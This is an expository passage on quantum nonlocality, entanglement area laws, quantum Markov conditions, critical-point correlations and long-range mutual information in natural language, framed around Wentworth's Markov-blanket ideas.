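Pilot-wave theory, which Louis de Broglie began in 1927 and David Bohm completed in 1952, includes the faster-than-light influence. Every particle always has a position, and a wave guides its motion. The wave for entangled particles depends on all their positions together, so what happens to one can instantly change the motion of another, however far away. The theory makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum theory, and some supporters answer the charge of fine-tuning by arguing that particles settle into the required distribution as a gas settles into thermal equilibrium. The theory gives Wentworth a giant classical causal model, but that model directly violates the locality premise because its edges can link events instantly across any distance.

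Superdeterminism keeps every causal influence inside a light cone but drops the assumption that the settings are independent of the particles. Something in the past affects both the particles and the choices of what to measure. The required correlation is surprisingly small. Any fixed local plan for answering loses the CHSH game for at least one of the four pairs of settings, and the best plans lose for exactly one. If the losing pair for each round's plan came up 14.6% of the time instead of 25%, with the other three equally likely, the winning rate would match the quantum one. The mutual information between the plan and the settings would then be about 0.046 bits per round.

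Superdeterminism is hard to believe because, in Boulder, the hidden cause would have had to be correlated with a combination of laser noise, digits of π and scenes from films. Shalm and colleagues allowed for a hidden cause from which each setting could be predicted slightly better than chance, with an advantage 15 times as large as their measured bias suggested, and their result remained significant. They call full superdeterminism fundamentally untestable. If experimenters could never treat their choices as independent of what they study, they would also lose the usual reason for trusting randomised medical trials.

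Retrocausal theories drop the same premise by letting the choice of setting affect the particle's earlier state. The influence can travel back along the particle's path to the source and then forward to the other side, so it need not cross empty space faster than light. Ismael and Schaffer grant that this provides a common source for the outcomes, but object that there is no independent evidence of backward causation. Wentworth's blankets in time depend on causal arrows running only from earlier to later. In retrocausal theories, as in Wheeler and Feynman's theory of delayed and advanced forces, the arrows also run backward.

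### Do entangled parts have states of their own?

Everettian, or "many-worlds", accounts drop the premise that each measurement has a single outcome. When Alice or Bob measures, both results occur, each in its own branch of the quantum state. Which of her results goes with which of his is settled only when their records are brought together. The product ab therefore has no single value in each round, so the derivation of S ≤ 2 fails at its first step.

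In 2000 David Deutsch and Patrick Hayden claimed that this account can be made completely local. They used the Heisenberg picture, in which the quantum state stays fixed and the observables change. Each qubit has its own set of operators, called its descriptor. An operation on one qubit changes only that qubit's descriptor. Together with the fixed state, the descriptors of all the qubits determine everything about the whole system.

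Suppose, for example, that the system is a pair of qubits. For each qubit, let Z be the observable with value +1 in state |0⟩ and −1 in |1⟩, and let X be the operator that swaps the two states. The fixed state is |00⟩, in which Z averages 1 and X averages 0.

1. After the standard operations that entangle the pair, the observable that Alice measures is X⊗1 and Bob's is X⊗Z, where the factors act on the two qubits of the fixed state and 1 leaves a qubit alone.

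2. Both observables contain an X on the first qubit, so both have an average of 0, and each result on its own is random.

3. Their product is X²⊗Z = 1⊗Z, because swapping twice changes nothing. Its average is 1, so Alice and Bob always agree.

4. If Alice rotates her qubit through an angle θ, her observable becomes cos θ (X⊗1) + sin θ (Z⊗X), and Bob's stays as it was. Her results are still random, but the average product is now cos θ.

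The angle θ is part of Alice's descriptor and not of Bob's, although no measurement on her qubit alone can reveal it. Detecting it requires comparing her results with Bob's. On this account each node of the graph has its own state and changes only through its own interactions, as Wentworth would want. But the state can be very large. With n qubits, each operator in a descriptor is a matrix with 4ⁿ entries, which is about a million for ten qubits. Someone who examines one qubit can access hardly any of this, so the descriptor is of little use as a summary.

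Pickering (2026), in *Locality in the Heisenberg picture*, disputes the claim of locality. Separability is the principle that the state of a whole depends only on the states of its parts and how they are arranged. Pickering argues that Deutsch and Hayden rely on a restricted version, spatial separability, and that their claim is false under a more general version that applies to space and time together. He adds that if descriptors are real physical properties, they are "non-qualitative", and so profoundly different from the properties used elsewhere in physics. A non-qualitative property usually involves a particular individual, such as being Napoleon's hat, unlike being black or weighing 200 grams. In the example above, Bob's observable X⊗Z has a place reserved for one particular other qubit, which suggests why someone might call descriptors non-qualitative.

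Ismael and Schaffer accept that nature is not separable. In the usual description, each spin of a singlet pair has a state that makes "up" and "down" equally likely along every axis. Two unrelated random spins have the same individual states, so the states of the parts do not determine the state of the pair. Ismael and Schaffer propose that the outcomes are correlated because they have a common ground instead of a common cause. They compare this to a gas, whose pressure, temperature and volume are linked because all three are manifestations of the same moving molecules. Similarly, they regard the entangled pair as more fundamental than either particle, and the two results as aspects of one underlying thing. Because particles have been interacting since the Big Bang, the most fundamental thing may be the universe as a whole. One version of their view assigns a quantum state only to all of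 spacetime and derives the state of every part from it.

They present this as an attractive interpretation that quantum theory does not require. Their disagreement with Deutsch and Hayden is largely about what counts as the state of a part, because descriptors determine the whole and the usual states of the parts do not. For Wentworth's purposes, the common ground has the same limitation as ρ in a quantum causal model. It explains why Alice's and Bob's results match, but conditioning on the singlet state leaves those results just as correlated, so the common ground cannot serve as a mediator.

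## Entanglement in matter: area laws, decay and conditional independence

A Bell test uses two carefully isolated particles. In a solid near absolute zero, by contrast, almost every particle is entangled with its neighbours, because interacting particles rarely reach their lowest total energy when each is in a separate state. Whether such matter contains anything like Markov blankets depends on how much entanglement crosses a boundary, and on whether the layer between two regions accounts for the correlations between them.

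### Entanglement entropy

Physicists describe a region A by a matrix ρ_A, from which they can calculate the probabilities for any measurement on A alone. Its von Neumann entropy is

S(A) = −Tr(ρ_A log₂ ρ_A) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where the pᵢ are the eigenvalues of ρ_A. A system is in a pure state if its own entropy is zero. Any entropy of a part then comes from entanglement with the rest, and S(A) is called the entanglement entropy.

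In the singlet from the Bell tests, (|↑↓⟩ − |↓↑⟩)/√2, each spin alone is equally likely to be up or down along any axis, so it has an entropy of one bit, but the pair has an entropy of zero. This is impossible for two coins, because a classical whole is at least as uncertain as each of its parts. The conditional entropy S(A,B) − S(B) is −1 bit, and *Entropic measures of quantum information* points out that a negative value can't be interpreted as leftover uncertainty. The mutual information is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 bits, twice as much as two coins can share.

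### Random states and area laws

Suppose a pure state of n qubits is picked at random, and let A be a subset of a qubits. The amplitudes form a table with one row for each of the 2ᵃ states of A and one column for each state of the rest. Each entry of ρ_A is found by multiplying two rows together column by column, taking the complex conjugate of one, and adding up the results. A row multiplied by itself gives about 1/2ᵃ. Two different rows give terms with random phases, which nearly cancel if there are many columns. So all 2ᵃ states are almost equally likely under ρ_A, and S(A) is close to a bits, the largest possible value. By a formula that Don Page proposed in 1993, the entropy of ten qubits out of 100 is on average less than 10⁻²⁴ bits below the maximum of ten.

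The entropy of a random state is therefore proportional to the volume of the region. An area law states instead that

S(A) ≤ C |∂A|

where |∂A| is the number of sites on the boundary and C does not depend on the region's size.

A lack of correlation between distant parts does not guarantee an area law, so an area law for matter has to come from its energy. In a random state, any two small regions are almost perfectly independent because their joint state is nearly uniform, yet each region is almost maximally entangled with the rest of the system.

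### Correlations in gapped ground states

A gapped system is a quantum system whose lowest energy level lies at least some fixed distance Δ below the rest, however large the system grows. In 2006 Matthew Hastings and Tohru Koma, and separately Bruno Nachtergaele and Robert Sims, proved that correlations decay exponentially in the ground states of such systems if the interactions are short-range. For observables P and Q at distance r,

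|⟨PQ⟩ − ⟨P⟩⟨Q⟩| ≤ C e^(−r/ξ)

Physicists call this exponential clustering. For a unique ground state, and in units where ħ = 1, the proof runs roughly as follows.

1. Subtract the averages, so that ⟨P⟩ = ⟨Q⟩ = 0. Acting with either observable on the ground state then produces only excited states. As time passes, ⟨P(t)Q⟩ therefore oscillates only at frequencies of Δ or more, and ⟨QP(t)⟩ only at −Δ or less.

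2. The average commutator ⟨[P(t),Q]⟩ contains both. A suitably weighted average over time removes the negative frequencies and leaves ⟨PQ⟩. Because there is nothing between −Δ and Δ, the weights can ignore times beyond some T, with an error that shrinks exponentially as ΔT grows.

3. At times shorter than about r/v, the Lieb–Robinson bound makes the commutator exponentially small. Setting T just below r/v gives the result, with a correlation length ξ of order v/Δ if the gap is small.

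A large gap thus means short-range correlations. If the gap closes as the system grows, the proof gives no fixed correlation length, and correlations may decay only as a power of distance.

### One dimension and compact descriptions

Hastings proved the first general area law in 2007, for gapped chains. The boundary of a stretch of chain is its two ends, so the entropy stays below a constant however long the stretch is. Hastings's constant can be enormous, since it is exponential in (log d)/ε, where d is the number of states per site and ε is the gap, according to Shiozaki (2026), in *Note*.

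Later proofs give much smaller constants. *The Rényi area law conjecture is false below α=1 in high dimensions* (Kuwahara, 2026) reviews their main tool, an operator K that leaves the ground state unchanged and multiplies the length of every state orthogonal to it by at most η. Any pure state can be written across a cut as Σ √pᵢ |aᵢ⟩|bᵢ⟩, where the pᵢ are the eigenvalues of ρ_A. The number of terms is the Schmidt rank, which is 1 for a product state. Suppose K multiplies the rank by at most D, and Dη² is at most 1/2.

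1. Let μ be the largest squared overlap between the ground state and any product state. Apply K to the best product state. The result has rank at most D, and after rescaling, its squared overlap with the ground state is at least μ/(μ + η²).

2. If a state is a sum of D such products, at least one of them has a squared overlap with the ground state of at least 1/D times that of the sum. Since no product state can do better than μ, it follows that μ ≥ μ/(D(μ + η²)).

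3. Rearranging gives μ ≥ 1/D − η² ≥ 1/(2D). Some product state is therefore a fair approximation to the ground state.

4. Applying K to it m times gives a state with rank at most Dᵐ and an error that falls as ηᵐ. The pᵢ must then decrease quickly, which limits the entropy to a constant times log D.

In a gapped chain, D need not grow with the length, because only a few interactions cross the cut.

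Small ranks also allow compact descriptions. A state of n sites has dⁿ amplitudes. Cut the chain after the first site and keep only the D largest terms, then do the same after the second site, and so on. Each amplitude becomes a product of matrices,

ψ(s₁, …, sₙ) ≈ M₁(s₁) M₂(s₂) ⋯ Mₙ(sₙ)

where sⱼ is the state of site j and no matrix is larger than D by D. Physicists call this a matrix product state. It takes about ndD² numbers, which is 500,000 for 100 qubits with D = 50, compared with about 10³⁰ amplitudes. The two halves of the chain are linked only through an index with D values, so in this case a summary of fixed size is enough at any length.

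The discarded terms have to be negligible, which a limit on S alone does not guarantee. Kuwahara explains that gapped chains meet a stricter condition. They obey an area law for every Rényi entropy,

S_α = log₂(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

which reduces to S as α approaches 1 and gives more weight to small pᵢ when α is below 1.

### Two dimensions

In two dimensions, the number of interactions across a cut grows with the cut's length, which makes it much harder to balance D against η. *An area law for 2D frustration-free spin systems* (Anshu, Arad and Gosset, 2022) proves an area law for a straight cut through a two-dimensional grid under two extra conditions. The system must be frustration-free, meaning that the ground state minimises every term of the energy separately. It must also be locally gapped, meaning that smaller patches of the grid also have a gap. Many real magnets fail the first condition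 because their interactions compete.

In October 2026 OpenAI released a proposed proof of the law, written by an internal model, that needs neither condition. According to *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), the proof requires only a unique ground state and a gap for the system as a whole. By 11 October, some results in OpenAI's release had been formalised in the proof-checking language Lean, but this one had not.

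The stricter area law for Rényi entropies fails, however. Suppose that a ground state includes a component with probability p, in which m pairs of qubits are maximally entangled across the cut. This component adds very little to S if p is tiny, but it makes S_α at least

m − (α/(1 − α)) log₂(1/p)

For m = 1,000, p = 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ and α = 1/2, the rare component adds less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ bits to S but makes S_α at least 500 bits. Kuwahara constructed gapped systems in two or more dimensions with rare components of this kind, where S obeys an area law but S_α grows with the volume for α below 1. Nobody would ever observe such an improbable component, so the result hardly affects the summaries people could use.

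An area law guarantees less in two dimensions than in one. Huang (2014), in *Two-dimensional local Hamiltonian problem with area laws is QMA-complete*, proved that finding the lowest energy of a two-dimensional system whose ground state obeys area laws can be extremely hard, even for a quantum computer. If two classes of computational problem are different, as most experts think, then some of these ground states have no classical description from which a computer could efficiently calculate local averages. The result leaves open whether this is also true of gapped systems.

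Area laws also depend on the geometry of space. *Spectral Small-Incremental-Entangling* (2025) recounts how Dorit Aharonov and colleagues disproved a generalised area law for arbitrary interaction graphs, which means that a sparse graph and a gap do not guarantee an area law. In their counterexample, a fixed number of interactions connects the two halves of a gapped system, but the entanglement between the halves grows with the system's size.

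### The vacuum

Even empty space is entangled. A quantum field behaves like a grid of oscillators, each coupled to its neighbours. For two oscillators with positions x₁ and x₂ and momenta p₁ and p₂, in units where ħ and the masses are 1, the energy is

½(p₁² + p₂²) + ½ω²(x₁² + x₂²) + ½κ(x₁ − x₂)²

The sum x₁ + x₂ oscillates at frequency ω and the difference x₁ − x₂ at a higher frequency, Ω = √(ω² + 2κ). The ground state is

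ψ ∝ exp[−ω(x₁ + x₂)²/4 − Ω(x₁ − x₂)²/4]

Multiplying out the squares gives a term (Ω − ω)x₁x₂/2 in the exponent, so ψ is a product of separate states only if the coupling κ is zero. The vacuum is the ground state of infinitely many oscillators coupled in this way.

The range of the correlations depends on the mass m of the field's particles. For a massive field, they fall with distance r roughly as e^(−r/λ), where λ = ħ/mc. For electrons, λ is 0.4 picometres, less than a hundredth of the width of an atom. Photons have no mass, so the vacuum correlations of the electric field fall more slowly, as 1/r⁴. In the 1980s, Stephen Summers and Reinhard Werner proved that measurements on adjoining regions of the vacuum could in principle violate Bell's inequality as strongly as measurements on a singlet do.

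A massless field has no energy gap, but its vacuum still follows an area law in three dimensions. Mark Srednicki calculated in 1993 that a ball of radius R has an entanglement entropy of about 0.3(R/a)² in natural units, where a is the spacing of the grid used to approximate the field. In a continuous field, a is zero and the entropy is infinite, because oscillations of ever shorter wavelength are entangled across the ball's surface.

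This entanglement is hard to detect at room temperature. Beyond about ħc/kT, which is eight micrometres at 300 K, thermal fluctuations dominate the correlations of the electromagnetic field.

### Screening off in a quantum system

Area laws limit how much a region shares with its surroundings, but they do not establish that a layer B screens off a region A from everything beyond, C. The classical definition of screening off fixes the value of B, and a quantum region has no complete list of values to fix. Physicists use entropies instead:

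I(A:C|B) = S(A,B) + S(B,C) − S(B) − S(A,B,C)

This quantum conditional mutual information has the same form as the classical formula. Elliott Lieb and Mary Beth Ruskai proved in 1973 that it is never negative, a result known as strong subadditivity.

Chen and Rouzé (2025), in *Quantum Gibbs states are locally Markovian*, explain that I(A:C|B) is zero exactly when someone who had lost A could restore the state of the whole by acting only on B. If it is small, they could restore the state approximately. This recovery condition could supply the definition of a blanket that a quantum version of the Telephone Theorem would need.

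Ground states are a simple case. If A, B and C together make up a system in a pure state, then S(A,B,C) = 0. Each part has the same entropy as the rest of the system, so S(A,B) = S(C), S(B,C) = S(A) and S(B) = S(A,C). Substituting these gives

I(A:C|B) = S(A) + S(C) − S(A,C) = I(A:C)

When the whole system is in a pure state, conditioning on B, the surroundings of a region A, does not change the mutual information I(A:C) between A and the rest of the system, C. In a gapped ground state, exponential clustering makes I(A:C) fall exponentially with the distance between A and C for a region A of fixed size, so the surroundings screen off any small region from distant parts of the system. In a random state, they do not screen it off. If A has a qubits, and A and B together make up well under half the system, A and C share almost 2a bits of mutual information, the most that A can share with anything.

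### Screening off at positive temperature

At temperature T, a system with energy operator H is in the state e^(−H/kT), divided by a constant. If the terms of H commute, the exponential splits into factors as it does for classical systems, so I(A:C|B) is exactly zero if no interaction directly joins A to C.

Most quantum materials have terms that do not commute. Chen and Rouzé proved that for short-range interactions at any temperature above zero,

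I(A:C|B) ≤ c₁ |A| |C| exp(c₂ min(|A|,|C|) − r/ξ)

where |A| and |C| are the numbers of sites, r is the distance between the two regions, and the constants depend on the temperature. Their proof shows how to repair A after someone has replaced its contents with noise. They simulate a heat bath that acts only on the sites of A, a quantum relative of the Gibbs sampler in Wentworth's Lightcone Theorem. The bath brings A back to thermal equilibrium with its surroundings, and its effects spread only a limited way into B.

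This bound is weak because of the factor e^(c₂|A|). For a cube A with L sites along each edge, B must be thicker than some multiple of L³ for the bound to be useful. In September 2026 Yang replaced the volume |A| in the exponent with the number of links that cross the boundary of A, in a bound that does not depend on the size of C. B now needs a thickness proportional to L², which is still far more than the width of a large cube. GPT-6 Astra Pro found the proof, which compares the thermal state with one in which all interactions between A and its surroundings are switched off.

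Kim, Yang and Lee (2026), in *High-temperature Gibbs states are uniformly Markovian and trivial*, went further in November, for temperatures above a fixed threshold. Their bound is

I(A:C|B) ≤ K min(|∂A|,|∂C|) e^(−r/R)

where R is the range of the interactions and K is a constant. The boundary now appears only as a factor, so the thickness needs to grow only as ln L. Even for a cube whose surface has 6 × 10¹⁶ sites, an extra 39R offsets the whole factor.

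| Result | Temperature | Thickness of B needed for a cube of L³ sites |
|---|---|---|
| Commuting terms | Any above zero | The range of the interactions |
| Chen and Rouzé | Any above zero | Proportional to L³ |
| Yang | Any above zero | Proportional to L² |
| Kim, Yang and Lee | Above a threshold | Proportional to ln L |

The November result also covers observers who see only part of the system, because A, B and C can be any three regions and the rest can be ignored. The other bounds require the three regions to make up the whole system. The proof writes the thermal state as a weighted average of product states. For qubits, it uses six states per site, up and down along each of three perpendicular axes. In general some weights could be negative, but above the threshold they are all positive and form an ordinary probability distribution. The state then contains no entanglement, so it could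 not violate a Bell inequality. The labels of the six states then behave like classical variables with interactions that decay rapidly.

The proven threshold is very high. For qubits that interact in pairs, the formula requires kT to be about 100,000 times the total interaction strength at each site. At room temperature kT is 0.026 electronvolts, so the interactions could be no stronger than about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts. The magnetic interactions between nuclear spins in an ordinary solid are weaker than that, but the theorem doesn't cover them because they are long-range. Chemical bonds, with energies of several electronvolts, are far too strong. Silicon's gap of 1.1 electronvolts is so much larger than kT at room temperature that the electrons in the crystal behave almost as they would at absolute zero, so exponential clustering is the more relevant guide.

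Long-range forces weaken the results. Yang proves that if interactions in D dimensions fall off faster than 1/r^(2D), the conditional mutual information falls at least as fast as a power of distance. For interactions that fall off at rates between 1/r^D and 1/r^(2D), his bound falls only as a power of ln r. He cites an earlier bound by Rosa-Ruiz and colleagues that falls as a power of distance throughout this range if each interaction involves a limited number of sites, but it includes a factor that grows exponentially with the size of one region. That result covers the 1/r⁶ attraction between neutral atoms but not the bare Coulomb force, for which a model would again need charge screening or an explicit field.

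### Information in a ring

The most troublesome exceptions are states with topological order, in which distant parts are uncorrelated but share information as a group. Alexei Kitaev's toric code is the standard example. It has a qubit on every edge of a square grid, and one condition for its lowest energy is that an even number of the edges at every vertex are in state 1. Edges in state 1 then form closed loops, and on a surface without holes or handles, the ground state is an equal superposition of all patterns of loops. The correlation between observables more than a few edges apart is exactly zero.

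Now take a ring-shaped region and ignore the rest of the grid, including the hole in the middle. Cut the ring into four sectors. Call two opposite sectors A and C, and the other two together B.

1. Draw a closed curve around the ring. Loops have no ends, so any loop that enters the area inside the curve has to leave it again. The total number of crossings is therefore even.

2. Whether the number of crossings in A is odd or even reveals nothing about C. But given the crossings in B, the parity in A determines the parity in C. This is the exclusive-or of two coins in a new form, and it contributes one bit to I(A:C|B).

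3. A complementary set of measurements obeys the same kind of rule and contributes a second bit.

The total is 2 bits, or 2 ln 2 in natural units, however large the ring and however far apart A and C are.

The entropies give the same answer. In the toric code, a region with a single boundary has S = α|∂A| − γ, where α is a constant and γ is one bit. For a region with two boundaries, the subtracted term is 2γ. The ring has two boundaries, and so does B, which is in two pieces. A and B together have one boundary, as do B and C together. The terms proportional to length cancel in I(A:C|B), which leaves −1 − 1 + 2 + 2 = 2 bits. *Strict area law implies commuting parent Hamiltonian* (Kim, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves that any two-dimensional state whose entropies all have exactly the form α|∂A| − γ is the ground state of some local energy operator with commuting terms. So even commuting terms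 give exact blankets only for someone with access to the whole system.

The rule about loops resembles Gauss's law. A vertex with an odd number of 1s acts as a charge, and the parity around the ring shows whether the hole contains an odd number of charges. As with electric flux, every larger ring that encloses no further charges has the same parity. This parity is only one bit, and it is the kind of constraint that survives in the Telephone Theorem. But it fails the redundancy condition for a natural latent because no part of the ring contains it.

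Heat destroys this information in two dimensions. At temperature T, each vertex has a small, almost independent chance of becoming a charge. The average parity around a hole with N vertices is tanh(J/kT)ᴺ, where J is the strength of each term in the energy. The same formula gives the correlation between distant magnets in a row. At J/kT = 3, a ring enclosing 100 vertices and 100 squares has a conditional mutual information of 0.57 bits, and a ring enclosing 1,000 of each has 0.00007 bits.

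Kim, Yang and Lee note that the topological contribution can survive at low temperatures in some models. One is a four-dimensional toric code, where disturbances form loops whose energy grows with their length, so heat creates only small ones. In real materials, the best-established topological order occurs in thin layers of electrons in strong magnetic fields, usually within a few degrees of absolute zero.

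### Cat states

A cat state, named after Schrödinger's cat, is a superposition of two very different states of a large system. The simplest is the GHZ state of n qubits, after Daniel Greenberger, Michael Horne and Anton Zeilinger:

(|00…0⟩ + |11…1⟩)/√2

Any part of the GHZ state (|00…0⟩ + |11…1⟩)/√2 has an entropy of one bit, so the state easily satisfies an area law. Its correlations do not decay with distance, since two qubits at opposite ends always give the same result when measured in the 0/1 basis. This is consistent with exponential clustering, which applies to the unique ground state of a gapped system. The GHZ state cannot be such a ground state, because distinguishing it from the same state with a minus sign requires access to every qubit, and short-range interactions therefore give both states the same energy.

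Here the failure of locality supports Wentworth's case. If A, B and C leave out at least one qubit, then I(A:C|B) = 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, so B screens off A from C. When each qubit is measured as 0 or 1, the shared bit is an exact natural latent, because every qubit reveals it and the qubits have no other correlation. If A, B and C include every qubit, S(A,B,C) is zero and the conditional mutual information rises to one bit. The extra bit is the choice between plus and minus, which is as hard to find as the parity of a million coin tosses.

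The sign is also very fragile. If each qubit independently has a 1% chance of an error that reverses the sign, the average trace of the original sign is multiplied by 0.98 for every qubit, which leaves about two billionths for 1,000 qubits. These errors do not affect the shared bit. In a uniformly magnetised piece of iron, the shared bit corresponds to the direction of magnetisation, which can be measured from any small part at temperatures up to about 770 °C.

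## Power-law correlations at critical points and in language

Iron loses its magnetisation at about 770 °C. Well above that temperature, the correlation between two distant atoms' magnetic directions falls exponentially with distance, and below it the correlation levels off at a constant. At the transition, the correlation falls as a power of distance. The interactions are still short-range, so Markov blankets remain, but information fades so slowly across successive blankets that it is hard to say what distance counts as far away. Correlations between letters and between words in long texts show a similar slow decay, and Markov blankets are harder to find in text.

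### A magnet at its critical temperature

In the two-dimensional Ising model, each spin on a square grid interacts with its four nearest neighbours. The critical temperature satisfies kT = 2J/ln(1 + √2), or about 2.27J. At that temperature, two spins r spacings apart have a correlation of about

⟨s₀s_r⟩ ≈ 0.70 / r^(1/4)

This correlation is still 0.22 at r = 100. In the one-dimensional row with J/kT = 1, it is about 10⁻¹² at the same distance.

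For two spins that are each equally likely to point up or down, a correlation of δ corresponds to

I = ½(1 + δ) log₂(1 + δ) + ½(1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ) ≈ 0.72 δ² bits

when δ is small. One critical spin therefore provides about 0.36/√r bits about another, or 0.036 bits at r = 100.

In the row, the correlation halves with every extra 2.5 spacings. In the critical grid, it halves only when the distance grows sixteenfold, whether the starting distance is 10 spacings or 10 million. The critical grid therefore has no correlation length to mark where "near" ends and "far" begins.

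The blanket condition still holds exactly, as Yang notes, so a closed ring of spins screens off its inside from its outside. To estimate how much information the ring carries about the spin s₀ at its centre, let r be the ring's radius and M the sum of its N spins.

1. Each spin on the ring has the same correlation with the centre, so ⟨s₀M⟩ ≈ 0.703 N/r^(1/4).

2. The spins on the ring are also correlated with one another. Averaging the power law over all pairs gives ⟨M²⟩ ≈ 0.726 N²/r^(1/4).

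3. The squared correlation between s₀ and M is ⟨s₀M⟩²/⟨M²⟩, or about 0.68/r^(1/4).

4. Multiplying this by 0.72 gives a lower bound on the information in bits.

| Distance r | Correlation with one spin | Bits from one spin | Bits from the whole ring (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.036 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.0036 | 0.049 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.022 | 0.00036 | 0.015 |

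No other feature of the ring could slow this decay, because even if every spin on the ring points up, the average of s₀ is only of order r^(−1/8). This limits the ring's information about s₀ to order r^(−1/4).

At the critical point, a few numbers can also summarise a block of spins for a distant observer. For two square blocks of L spins a side, a distance r apart, the correlation between their total magnetisations falls roughly as (L/r)^(1/4). Correlations involving other features of a block, such as its energy or how its magnetisation changes from one side to the other, fall faster by at least a further factor of L/r. As with the multipole moments of a star, a distant observer can start with one number and add others only when working closer in. Unlike in the star's case, the leading correlation here fades only over an enormous distance.

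### What survives at infinite distance

Mathematicians use tail events to describe what information survives at long distances in an infinite system. These events are a standard part of the theory of Gibbs measures and appear in Hans-Otto Georgii's textbook on it. A tail event is one that an observer could determine while ignoring any finite region, however large. "The average of all the spins is positive" is an example, because no finite number of spins can change that average. The tail is trivial if every tail event has probability 0 or 1, in which case an observer who knows the model can learn nothing more from infinitely far away.

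In the two-dimensional Ising model with no external field, the spins settle into one of two phases below the critical temperature, mostly up or mostly down. The sign of the magnetisation is then a tail event with probability ½, and if the temperature is known, the sign is the only information that survives at arbitrarily large distances. At kT = 2J, for instance, the average spin is about +0.91 or −0.91. The correlation between two spins levels off at 0.83, so they still share 0.58 bits however far apart they are. At the critical temperature and above, the average spin is zero and the tail is trivial. If the observer doesn't know the temperature, information about it also survives, as in the one-dimensional row.

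The Telephone Theorem gives the same limits for a chain of nested rings, one bit below the critical temperature and none at or above it. But it gives no rate, because its proof shows only that the information approaches a limit. The limit is zero both at kT = 3J and at the critical temperature. At kT = 3J, the correlation length is about two spacings, and the correlation at r = 100 is below 10⁻²⁰. At the critical temperature, the correlation at the same distance is 0.22.

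Wentworth sums up his theorem by saying that information not perfectly conserved is completely lost. At a critical point, the ring's information falls only tenfold each time the distance grows 10,000-fold, so some imperfectly conserved information remains at every distance an experimenter could reach.

### Correlations between letters

A text is a one-dimensional sequence, and one-dimensional systems with short-range interactions have no critical point at any positive temperature. If each letter depended directly only on its near neighbours, the mutual information between two letters should fall exponentially with the distance between them.

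Ebeling and Pöschel (1994), in *Entropy and Long range correlations in literary English*, measured the mutual information between letters in *Moby Dick* and Grimm's Tales, each more than a million characters long. Between 25 and 1,000 letters apart, their smoothed values fitted a constant plus a term that fell as d^(−0.37), where d is the distance in letters. The constant represents the spurious information that any finite sample produces. The power-law term was less than half the constant at 25 letters and only about a tenth of it at 1,000, where the data also fluctuated strongly, so the results suggested a power law but did not establish one.

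Two decades later, Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, compared such measurements with what different models can produce. In a Markov chain with finitely many states, a table of probabilities governs each step. If the chain can get from any state to any other and does not cycle, the mutual information falls as |λ₂|^(2d), where λ₂ is the table's second-largest eigenvalue. For the chain of coin reports with a 10% error rate, λ₂ is 0.8. The same exponential decay occurs in hidden Markov models, where the chain is invisible and each state produces one visible symbol. Grammars that build a sequence as a branching tree can instead produce a power law.

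The texts they measured, which included English Wikipedia, articles from *Slate* and a French corpus, looked like the tree grammars, as did a Bach partita and a human chromosome. They compared all of these with a line of spins from the critical Ising model. They noted that the long-range information seemed to come mostly from poems in the French sample and from HTML-like markup in Wikipedia, so part of the effect may come from layout.

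A Markov chain could imitate a text over any fixed distance if its states recorded enough past symbols. But with only four symbols and a memory of 1,000 steps, its table would need about 10⁶⁰² entries.

More data has since made the slow decay clearer. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, counted about a billion pairs of characters at each distance d in a large collection of web pages. The mutual information between characters fell steeply over the first 5 to 10 characters. At large distances it fell as about d^(−0.12), over at least a hundredfold range of d. In Wikipedia it was smaller and seemed to drop more abruptly beyond about 1,000 characters.

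### How much one half of a text reveals about the other

Information between single letters can be a poor guide to how a text is organised. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, give the example of a sequence of identical symbols. The last symbol can be predicted perfectly from the first, however long the sequence is, but only one symbol has to be remembered. They also constructed two families of normally distributed variables in which the information between pairs falls with distance in exactly the same way. In one family, the information between the two halves of a sequence grows as a power of its length, while in the other it grows only logarithmically. It also grows logarithmically in one-dimensional critical systems in physics.

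They therefore used large language models to estimate directly the information shared between adjacent halves of a passage. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. They scored the second half with and without the first half as context, and took the difference as the estimate. In books published before 1919 and in Wikipedia, the estimate grew roughly as L^β, where L is the passage length, over passages of thousands of tokens. Wolfgang Hilberg had proposed such a law in 1990, with β = ½, based on the results of a guessing game that Claude Shannon played with human readers.

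Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, extended the measurements to documents of about 131,000 tokens. With four language models and 500 documents of each type, they found exponents of 0.60 to 0.66 for books and 0.56 to 0.63 for scientific papers. They also tested whether the pattern is the same at every scale. If it is, multiplying the lengths of both the earlier and later passages by a factor k should multiply the shared information by k^β, whatever the original lengths. The measurements followed this rule closely for k = 2, 4 and 8. Shuffling distant chunks of the earlier text, but leaving each chunk intact, reduced the growth in shared information.

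Computer code and machine-checked proofs did not follow this pattern. In code, each doubling of the context helped about equally up to around 1,000 characters and less after that, so no single power law fitted.

A cut through a text is a single point, however long the text is. If each word interacted directly only with words within a fixed range, a fixed number of words beside the cut would form a blanket, and the information shared across the cut could not exceed a constant. This is the one-dimensional version of an area law, and the measured texts exceed that bound. Scheibner and colleagues make the same argument from prediction. If interactions had range R, text more than R characters back could not improve a guess about the next character, but in their web pages, text about 10,000 characters back still helped. In poems the improvement seemed to stop.

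The growth also limits how small a summary can be. If a variable Λ makes the two halves independent, then

I(first half; second half) ≤ H(Λ)

so any mediator must contain at least as many bits as the halves share. Chen and colleagues use this inequality to show that a language model's stored record of the past must grow at least as fast as L^β if the model is to capture all the dependence. With β = 0.6, a text ten times as long needs a summary about four times as long. That is much less than the text itself, but it is not a fixed handful of numbers.

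If the two halves shared only a fixed list of hidden quantities, like the bias of a coin, their shared information would grow logarithmically. Two batches of n flips of a coin with unknown bias share about ½ log₂ n bits, because each batch determines the bias more precisely as n grows. With K unknown numbers, the total is about (K/2) log₂ n. A power law eventually exceeds this for any fixed K, so if the power law continues indefinitely, no finite list of parameters can mediate between the halves.

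Whether it does continue is uncertain. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that estimates of text entropy converge so slowly that the observed scaling might be an effect of limited length. Lufkin and colleagues also point out that the gain in a model's predictions is a proxy for the true mutual information and need not equal or even bound it.

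### How a tree shortens distances

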